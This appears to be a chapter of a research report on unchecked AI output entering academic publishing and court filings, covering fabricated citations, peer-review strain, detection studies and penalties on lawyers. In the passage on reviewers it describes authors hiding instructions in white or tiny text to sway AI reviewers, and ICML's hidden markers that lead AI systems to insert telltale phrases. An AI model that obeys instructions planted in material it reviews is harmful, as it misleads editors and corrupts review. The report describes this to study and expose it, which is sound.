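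Software also differs from most office work because a project can block a change until a second person approves it. Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, requires human review of every pull request. Such requirements may be one reason reviews at the Jellyfish firms got longer instead of disappearing. Birch had no such requirement and could send its report as soon as the deadline came. But a software company can also drop the requirement. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

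## How much unchecked AI work is entering research publishing, and why?

Academic journals and conferences, like most software teams, have someone other than the author check work before it goes out. In peer review, researchers in the same field read a paper and advise an editor on whether to publish it. The software firms in Chen and Stratton's data could move their own staff from coding to review, but journals rely on volunteers, who can decline.

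### More papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of AI in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

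The researchers had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if it looked enough like the rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the author's first such abstract, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

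By this measure, adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The smallest increase was 23.7%, on arXiv, among researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3%, on bioRxiv, among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia. It makes sense that people who find it harder to write in English would gain most. This part of the gain need not mean less checking, because a biologist can save weeks on wording and still verify every result.

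The size of the increase is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that if authors are counted as adopting AI from their first abstract detected as AI-assisted, their output will seem to rise afterwards even if AI has no effect. Suppose an author posts papers at random times and the detector picks out one in five at random. The month before the first detection can't contain a detected paper, so on average it has 20% fewer papers than usual. Output in later months is normal, but looks 25% higher by comparison.

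The analysis was repeated with a detector that only looked for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Authors' output seemed to rise by about 45% after their first abstract with one of these words, compared with about 43% after their first abstract flagged for AI use.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that this error exists but argue that it is too small to explain the whole increase. In one new test, they used 2023 papers to identify adopters, then compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022, so that the month before adoption no longer mattered. Output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% with a stricter detector, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. However, the test has no comparison group, so it would also pick up any general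 growth in publishing. Another test compared adopters with a group that included later adopters and found a rise of about 7%, which the researchers consider a lower bound.

AI users probably did post more papers, but an increase of 7% to 25% is more plausible than one of 24% to 89%. Neither range shows that AI caused the increase, since researchers may take up AI because they already have a lot to write. The data end in June 2024, and AI systems can now do far more for a paper than improve its English.

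More recent figures show only total submissions, which are growing fast. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million, and that submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Launching journals can also raise a publisher's total, and a paper rejected by one journal and sent to another is counted twice, so arXiv submissions are a better guide to how much people are writing. These rose by 14.3% in 2025. From January to August 2026 they were 26.8% higher than in the same months of 2025, according to Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*.

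Growth was even faster in mathematics, at 33.5%. The share of active mathematics authors who posted at least ten papers in eight months more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.49%. These authors aren't necessarily careless. Mathematics is one of the fields where AI helps most, partly because a computer can check a formal proof.

### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated citations, which refer to works that don't exist, are better evidence of how many papers contain unchecked AI work than the total number of papers is. Searching for a title takes about a minute, so if a reference is fabricated, very likely nobody looked it up.

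Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each cited title in two databases of academic work. For titles they couldn't find, they used a language model to correct badly extracted text and remove non-academic sources, such as websites. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

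A title that can't be found may still belong to an obscure but real paper, so Zhao and colleagues measured how often their search failed before people used AI. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed, and they attribute the increase to AI. For example, if the search used to fail for 1% of references and now fails for 1.4%, about 0.4% of references are fabricated, though the method can't identify which ones.

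By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when AI tools began to search the literature and compile reference lists, rather than just help with the writing.

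The method would also count anything else that made references harder to find after 2022, such as authors citing more recent papers that the databases hadn't yet added. But fabricated citations were more common in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, and in fields where such signs were common. A delay in the databases wouldn't easily explain that.

Fabricated citations are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few entirely fake ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. The typical author involved seems to have accepted a few AI suggestions without looking them up. Some may have checked nearly all their references, then run out of time or patience.

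### Why the counts differ

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to The Lancet. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Of these papers, 91% had only one or two.

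The rate is about ten times as high at conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three of the main conferences, in 2024 and 2025. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

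Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, made a similar count for research on teaching computing. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained details they could show to be false and repeated searches found no matching publication. At the field's largest US conference, 2.3% of the 2026 papers contained such a reference.

| Study | What it counts as fabricated | Latest result |
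|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | Untraceable titles above the pre-AI rate | 0.27% of references, August 2025 |
| Lancet audit | References that an AI system judged to be fabricated and not just badly formatted | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | References that people couldn't find, or with at least two wrong details | 3.7% of papers, EMNLP 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | References with provably false details and no matching publication | 2.3% of papers, 2026 |

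Some of the difference is real, because researchers who study language models probably use them more than the average doctor does, and the problem has grown so fast that a count from 2025 is already old. The first row of the table also gives a share of references, while the others give shares of papers. The share of papers affected is usually higher, since a paper with 40 references has 40 chances to include a fabricated one.

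Estimates also depend on the method used. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with a few untraceable references rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70. That is more than six times the Lancet audit's rate for 2025, although both cover biomedical research. The audit could verify only 97.1 million of the more than 125 million references it collected. One reader of the Retraction Watch article argued that the most blatant fabrications are probably among the rest, which lack a working identifier. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, complained that the Lancet letter gave too little detail about its AI method.

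Automatic checks can also produce many false alarms. Sakai and colleagues used software to pick out 2,950 papers with suspicious references and checked them by hand. Only one in ten contained a fabricated reference. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 suspicious references, 229 were correct in the paper itself and wrong only in the publisher's database.

The upward trend is more reliable than any estimate of how common the errors are, because each study used the same method throughout and found a steep rise. But the studies measure only the most visible errors. An AI system can also cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it, and someone has to read the paper to find out. A few per cent of papers in the worst-affected fields contain clear proof of unchecked AI work. The true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

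Many researchers do check AI output. Achim cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time. Of those scientists, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

### Career pressure or inexperience?

Zhao and colleagues compared the last-named authors on papers with fabricated citations and on other papers from the same field and time. In many fields, the last-named author is the senior member of the team. Before 2023, those who later cited non-existent work had published 62% fewer papers than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up, and their output relative to the comparison group had grown 1.9-fold on arXiv and 3.1-fold on SSRN.

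The cause appears to be career pressure. Young researchers compete for a limited number of jobs, and a long list of publications helps, so some of them may use AI to write more papers than they can check. Flemyng told Retraction Watch that academia has a "perverse incentive for fast science" and that she isn't surprised that "corners are being cut". If AI also raises the number of papers a candidate needs, as Wang's model of research assistants predicts, the pressure would keep growing.

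But the same pattern would appear if these authors were inexperienced and under no pressure. A newcomer has many papers left to read, so a fabricated title doesn't stand out to him as it would to someone who has worked on a narrow subject for twenty years. Fabricated citations are also more common in papers by one author or a small team, where fewer people can spot them.

The rise in output is no better as evidence of pressure. A student who had published nothing before 2023 and has two papers in 2025 is at the start of a career, while a professor who was already publishing ten papers a year has much less room to increase output. AI also helps people who would never have written a paper before to write one. A retired engineer with no career at stake might post five papers in a year with invented references, and he would fit the pattern too.

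Separating the two explanations would require comparing people with equal experience but different amounts to lose, such as researchers on temporary contracts and researchers with permanent posts who have published the same number of papers. Another way would be to follow the same people over time. If pressure is the cause, their fabricated citations should become more common before a decision about a job or promotion and less common after it. None of these studies has either kind of data.

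By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit, so a researcher with one invented reference in a list of fifty has had little to fear. Two former editors of medical journals want publishers to retract every such paper. Topaz prefers corrections for minor cases, many of which he considers "likely honest mistakes".

### Why reviewers miss them

Moderators at arXiv screen new papers but don't systematically check reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times as many fabricated citations per reference as those they accepted, so they catch some of the worst. Yet Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated citations got past them. Peer review did no better, since 85.3% of the fabricated citations in bioRxiv preprints were still there when the preprints appeared in journals. The most influential tenth of journals had clearly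 lower rates, but among most of the rest, a journal's influence made little difference.

Sakai and colleagues blame reviewers' lack of time. At the conferences they studied, reviewers often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar subjects, and those who submit reviews late may have their own papers rejected. Reviewers therefore have a much stronger reason to finish on time than to look up references, as Birch did when its client could see the delivery date but not the checks.

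Journals also have trouble finding reviewers. Achim cites figures from a widely used submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers agreed to about as many reviews as before, but editors had to send twice as many invitations to get them. The success rate of invitations began falling long before AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

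If reviewers' total time stays the same and the number of papers grows by a factor of *k*, each paper gets 1/*k* of the time it used to. A field with 1,000 papers a year and 6,000 hours of reviewing would have six hours for each paper. That would fall to five hours with 1,200 papers and three with 2,000.

This assumes reviewers divide their time equally. Suppose the 200 extra papers are all weak and an editor can recognise and reject each one in ten minutes. That takes about 33 hours, and the other papers still get almost six hours each. The extra volume does little harm as long as editors can quickly tell which papers deserve a full review.

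### When polish stops being a good sign

Editors may be losing that ability. Good writing used to be a rough guide to good research, because people who had thought carefully about a problem could usually explain it precisely. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing in preprints by sentence and word length, then checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

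They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Weak papers may now sound as scholarly as strong ones, much as AI made weak job applications look tailored on Freelancer.com. Alternatively, reviewers may recognise AI-sounding prose and mark it down, even when the research is good. In that case, publication would be a poor measure of quality for these papers.

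Achim models what happens to peer review when it becomes easier to make weak work look strong. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious a paper is. She decides how thoroughly reviewers should examine each kind of paper, and reviewers decide how much time to spend.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the first step. Suppose a thorough review is worth 6 units of effort to an author, and journals give one only to ambitious papers. Writing an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 4 units and a weak one 9, so only strong researchers write them, and the editor can tell the two groups apart. AI then halves the effort for both. A weak researcher can now write a paper that looks ambitious with 4.5 units of effort, less than the 6 the review is worth.

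The editor can respond by asking for papers twice as ambitious, which brings the weak researcher's cost back up to 9, but longer papers with more experiments take longer to review. She can also make imitation less attractive by reviewing ambitious papers less thoroughly and modest ones more thoroughly, but reviewers then spend too little time on the best work and too much on the rest. If AI keeps getting cheaper, she may eventually have to stop separating the groups and review every paper the same way.

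Achim assumes that reviewers volunteer because they want to help establish important results, so they leave when too much of their time goes to weak work. Suppose an hour spent on strong work is worth 10 to science and an hour on weak work is worth 2. If half of the reviewing time goes to strong work, the average hour is worth 6, but if only a quarter does, it is worth 4. A reviewer who values her own research time at 5 an hour would volunteer in the first case and decline in the second. Each reviewer who leaves reduces the total reviewing time, so the remaining reviewers can verify even less.

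Achim proves that once technology passes a certain level, the time reviewers spend and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see the quality of the work directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce either. A fall isn't necessarily a loss for society, since researchers also use fewer resources to produce papers.

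The model doesn't show that science has reached this point. The figures on invitations can't confirm it, because reviewers were already declining more often before AI arrived. The model also leaves out growth in the number of researchers or papers, so the 1/*k* rule describes a separate burden on top of that growth. Finally, the model assumes that authors know how good their own work is. An author who hasn't checked an AI system's output doesn't know, and may sincerely submit a weak paper as a strong one.

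### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers also use AI to save time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings together 230 sources on how AI is changing the writing and reviewing of papers. One study estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of reviews at four AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. Another found that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points.

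These estimates rely on the style of the text, so they may count reviewers who read the paper closely and used AI only to tidy up the report. The organisers of ICML, another machine learning conference, used a more direct test in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI. To catch those who did, the organisers hid markers in the manuscripts that lead an AI system to include a telltale phrase in any review it writes. A reviewer who leaves such a phrase in a report can't have checked it very carefully. The organisers checked the suspicious reviews by hand and penalised reviewers who had broken the agreement.

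Some conferences now openly use AI to review papers. For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received a labelled AI review as well as human ones. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations. Whether such systems can replace scarce human reviewing time is a separate question.

All this may form a loop in which authors submit more papers, overloaded reviewers turn to AI, authors write for the AI reviewers, and conferences respond with new rules that authors then evade. Wang and colleagues call this an arms race, but they separate what researchers have observed from what they have inferred.

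There is fairly good evidence that AI adds to reviewers' work. At the management journal *Organization Science*, submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT came out, mostly because of manuscripts that a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted, and the load on editors and reviewers grew. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. But these figures come from only two venues, and machine learning was attracting more researchers anyway.

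Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers. An audit in July 2025 found 18 arXiv preprints with hidden instructions, often in white or tiny text, that told AI reviewers to be favorable or specified what they should write. Subtler methods have also worked in experiments. In one, researchers repeatedly rewrote the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the evidence, and raised the scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten.

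The evidence for the other links is weaker. Heavier workloads and AI-written reviews have mostly been documented in separate studies, so the claim that one led to the other is an inference. A reviewer with only one paper to read might use AI just as readily because reviewing is unpaid and dull. Researchers also know little about how authors change their papers when they expect an AI reviewer, except that a few hide instructions to it in the text. Experiments show many ways to evade detectors, but Wang and colleagues report that hardly any study has followed a real conference from a new rule through authors' evasion to the organisers' response.

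The long-term effects seem to be the least well established. AI systems learn from published papers and search them for answers, so errors in today's papers could end up in tomorrow's. But nobody has yet traced a particular AI-written paper into a later system and from there into another paper. Fabricated citations show how errors could also spread without passing through a later AI system. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these works don't exist. An author who looks up a suspicious reference may therefore find an entry and conclude that the work exists.

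## Why do fabricated citations keep reaching the courts despite penalties?

Courts receive more fabricated citations every year, even though a lawyer who cites an invented case takes a bigger risk than a researcher who cites an invented paper. The opposing lawyer is paid to find flaws in the brief, and the judge can fine whoever signed it.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists ten of these fabricated cases. On 22 June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

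### Counting the cases that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with content invented by AI, mostly citations. According to the legal data company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Less than ten months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712.

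People who represent themselves account for 885 of the US decisions, and lawyers for 587. The other 20 or so involve expert witnesses, judges, prosecutors and others. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down the US total by year, and Vaquill does the same for lawyers.

| Year | All US decisions | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
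| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 12 October |

Lawyers have legal training and access to legal databases, and they can lose their licences. Someone suing a former employer without a lawyer may have only a chatbot and may not know how to look up a case. That person also isn't competing for clients, so their mistake isn't evidence that competition stops people from checking.

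A decision gets into the database only if somebody notices the problem and the judge writes about it. The database therefore misses invented cases that nobody looks up and those that opponents spot just before they settle. It includes warnings, and a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers write with AI, so the number of cases involving fabricated citations can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output. If lawyers tripled their use of AI and those cases only doubled, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings would contain fabricated citations than before.

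### Are small firms worse at checking?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases from the database that were decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices, 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

The figures show that small firms check less only if their share of the cases is larger than their share of the profession. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but doesn't give their share. If nine in ten firms are that small, they would make up about 90% of the sample even if firm size made no difference. Small firms may still check less, perhaps because they have fewer staff and can't afford to turn work away.

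It would be better to compare small firms' share of fabricated citations with their share of court filings. A firm with 1,000 lawyers may have hundreds who draft contracts and never file a brief, so counting lawyers would make large firms look more careful than they are. A large firm may also have a second lawyer who catches an invented case before the brief is filed. Small firms really would file more fabricated citations then, but the cause would be that nobody else reads their drafts, rather than that they face more competition.

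### What lawyers tell the judge

Lawyers caught with fabricated citations usually have to explain themselves to the court. For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, 404 Media went through court records from dozens of cases to find these explanations.

Lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer was handling an appeal for free in an area of law he didn't know, so he hired a paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the draft and filed it without looking up the cases. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer whom he called "experienced and credentialed". A Texas lawyer discovered that his law clerk had written a response with AI.

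When a lawyer gives work to a clerk and the clerk gives it to an AI system, the lawyer may not know that the draft contains AI output. He reads it as the work of someone he trusts, while the clerk may assume that he will check it before he signs. The citations can go unchecked even if neither of them is under much pressure.

Several lawyers said they had run out of time. One in Indiana, who had a busy schedule and three days to file a brief, said he couldn't carefully review his paralegal's draft. One in South Carolina blamed haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits when they lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline, and they missed false descriptions of five cases.

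Courts set these deadlines, and a three-day limit can leave too little time for checks even if the lawyer has no competitors. Caseload has more to do with competition, because lawyers decide how many clients to accept and may fear losing those they turn away. 404 Media reports that some lawyers blamed pressure from their employers or the profession to handle more cases and get more done.

Other lawyers said they did not know that AI makes up cases. One in California said this after filing a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated, and had to pay $10,000. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had verified her citations, but with Westlaw's AI-assisted legal research tool, which she mistook for its ordinary database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17%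 to 33% of the time, although newer versions may do better.

Finally, some lawyers were ill or grieving. One in New York described dizziness and confusion, and another said her husband's recent death had affected her concentration.

All of these people were speaking to a judge who was about to decide on a penalty, and some explanations do reduce it. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred* describes an Oregon court that could have fined a lawyer $16,500 for a brief with 15 invented cases, but settled on $10,000 after noting his serious health problems. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported on a Delaware case in which two of three lawyers were fined. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

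Lawyers therefore have reason to exaggerate illness, ignorance and impossible deadlines. They have little reason to admit that they skipped the check to fit in another paying client, since that is unlikely to win sympathy. Their explanations probably understate how much money and competition matter, but we can't tell by how much. They are fairly good evidence that haste and poor supervision contribute to fabricated citations, but weak evidence that competition causes either.

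One lawyer in Hawaii, who had paid a $100 fine and had less to gain from an excuse, told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer there uses AI to some degree and that it is a problem only for those who get caught. Someone who believes this may feel foolish spending an afternoon on checks that others skip, even if no client has asked for faster work.

### More cases without lawyers

Most of the US decisions in the database involve people without a lawyer, and many more such people are now in court. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases. That share rose from 11.4% in the fiscal year ending September 2023 to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

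The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. In patent law and other fields that need specialists, the share barely changed.

Each case also generates more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the average case without a lawyer had 23.3 entries in the court's log of motions, responses and orders in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases took about as long as before, so if nearly twice as many arrive each year, a court will have nearly twice as many open at any time. Shah and Levy note that federal courts can't add judgeships the way magazines can hire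 more editors, because only Congress can create them.

Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They say their evidence is descriptive and does not establish the effect of any AI model, because everyone got access at once and there is no group without AI for comparison. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94%, and that the increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends.

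Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglect other causes of the increase in filings, which had already begun by 2021. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on their bills are more likely to end up in court and less able to pay a lawyer. After the 2008 financial crisis, the share of federal cases that were self-represented grew from 10% to 14%. In 2025, the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who can't afford to.

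Those agencies can't explain the jump to 14.5%, because it came before Trump returned to office. The share of self-represented cases also didn't rise in 2021 or 2022, when filings in general did. Economic hardship is harder to rule out, since it would also produce more civil rights and foreclosure cases than patent disputes. AI probably accounts for a good part of the increase, but nobody has shown how much.

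Georgetown Law also doubts the detector, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal writing. However, about half of the complaints in their sample predate modern AI, and the detector wrongly flagged only one of those 800. The detector seems to produce few false alarms on legal text, but it could still miss a lot of AI writing.

For Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, researchers ran one detector at different settings on the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. It flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of them as AI-written. The researchers then calibrated detectors for four state courts using filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly involved AI. By this more cautious method, the AI-assisted share of complaints in Santa Clara rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

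A complaint written with AI may still be accurate and carefully checked. Georgetown Law objects to calling poor litigants a burden and points out that, in Shah and Levy's own data, these litigants now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often. Someone with a good claim who could never have written it down before benefits from AI, even if judges have more to read.

Courts gain nothing from the time they spend on fabricated citations, and they lose that time for people whose lawyers cited real law. Lagesen (2025), chief judge of Oregon's Court of Appeals, writes in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* that AI may look to a busy lawyer like a shortcut but can be "a long cut to justice".

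Overloaded judges might in turn check less. Langham found eight US decisions from 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 in which a judge was responsible for AI errors. Lawyers who rely on such rulings may repeat the errors. But eight is a small number, and the count does not show that those judges were busier than others.

### What a false citation costs

Vaquill found a monetary penalty in only 158 of the database's 587 US decisions involving lawyers, or about 27%. The median penalty was $3,000, less than the one in *Mata*.

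The largest penalty was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal lawsuit in Oregon in which filings cited 15 invented cases. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, it included a $15,500 fine and $94,704 towards the other side's legal fees. The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. ABA Journal reported that he called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", so it is a poor guide to what most lawyers can expect.

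In *Ringo*, Oregon's Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $500 for each of two invented cases and $1,000 for a false statement of law, $2,000 in all. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the judge in *Couvrette* used the same rates to calculate a fine. Lawyers can now see in advance that citing more invented cases will bring a larger fine. But the rates don't affect the chance of getting caught, and the fine for a single invented case is less than many lawyers charge for two hours' work.

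Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to read every case she cites, and could bill that time at $300 an hour. Reading them would cost her $1,800, so a $3,000 fine makes it worthwhile only if her chance of being fined exceeds 60%. Looking up whether 20 cases exist might take her 20 minutes, or $100 of billable time, which is worthwhile if that chance is just over 3%. Small fines may therefore explain why lawyers don't read the cases they cite, but they are a less convincing explanation for citing cases that don't exist. This suggests that many of these lawyers either never weighed the risk or thought someone else had checked.

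The errors may be changing as this calculation would predict. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A quick search won't reveal these. Better AI tools could produce the same shift even if lawyers checked no differently, because a tool that can search a legal database is less likely to invent a case but may still misquote one.

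AI can also make up evidence. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that ChatGPT had invented police testimony in a murder case (*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

Besides fines, lawyers risk professional sanctions, which Vaquill counted in 116 US decisions. Colorado suspended one lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, and a federal appeals court barred two others from appearing before it for six months. A fine can also affect a lawyer's later cases. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned a lawyer from Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm, over motions that cited eight invented cases. Calvert writes that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him take part in a case there, partly because he hadn't shown that he had learned from the Wyoming one.

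Judges often punish lawyers more for how they behave after getting caught than for failing to check. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The Colorado lawyer had found the problem before his hearing, told nobody, and then blamed an intern. Leniency for honesty gives lawyers a reason to correct their errors quickly, which saves the court time. But a lawyer who skips the check can also expect a small penalty as long as she apologises promptly.

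Unlike fines, fee awards go to the people who had to do the checking. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), Oregon's appeals court awarded the opponent $8,044. Such awards make the person who caused the checking pay for some of it, and they give opponents a better reason to look for false citations. They don't compensate the court for its time.

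### Florida's signature rule

Some courts have required lawyers to disclose AI use. Several of Florida's local courts did so in different ways, so lawyers' duties varied across the state. The Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders with one rule in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Under that rule, in force since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

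The rule applies to lawyers and people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. Judges can respond to a false citation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use.

A disclosure rule can reveal that a lawyer used AI, but not whether she checked the result. It can also give lawyers a reason to hide their AI use, as it did for bug hunters when curl asked them to declare theirs. Florida's rule avoids both problems. But lawyers already had a duty to get their citations right, so the rule mainly makes that duty explicit and lists penalties, and a lawyer can still sign without reading the cases.

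It is too early to know whether the rule works. In August, a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar over filings with at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. The case is weak evidence that the rule is failing, since appeals take months and he may well have submitted the filings before June.

### Why cases rose along with sanctions

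The number of cases involving fabricated citations has risen even as more lawyers have been fined. This doesn't necessarily mean that penalties fail to deter lawyers, because lawyers are also using AI more and courts are getting better at noticing fabrications.

Better detection probably explains a large part of the rise in cases involving lawyers, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. Charlotin started the database in April 2025, so he had to search for older decisions, from a time when fewer people were looking for them. He now asks readers to send him cases and has built a program that checks references. In one case from January 2026, the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin reports that his program found at least two examples.

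There were 361 lawyer cases in 2026 up to 12 October, or about 1.3 a day, compared with 0.6 a day in 2025. Growth has slowed since then, as the daily rate has roughly doubled in a year after growing fifteenfold the year before.

Greater use of AI could account for a doubling of fabricated citations. The share of federal complaints that Shah and Levy's AI detector flagged grew eighteenfold between 2023 and early 2026, or roughly threefold each year. If lawyers' use of AI in briefs grew anywhere near as fast, they are now filing fewer fabricated citations per AI-assisted brief, and the penalties may be having some effect. But people without lawyers filed many of those complaints, so lawyers' use may have grown more slowly.

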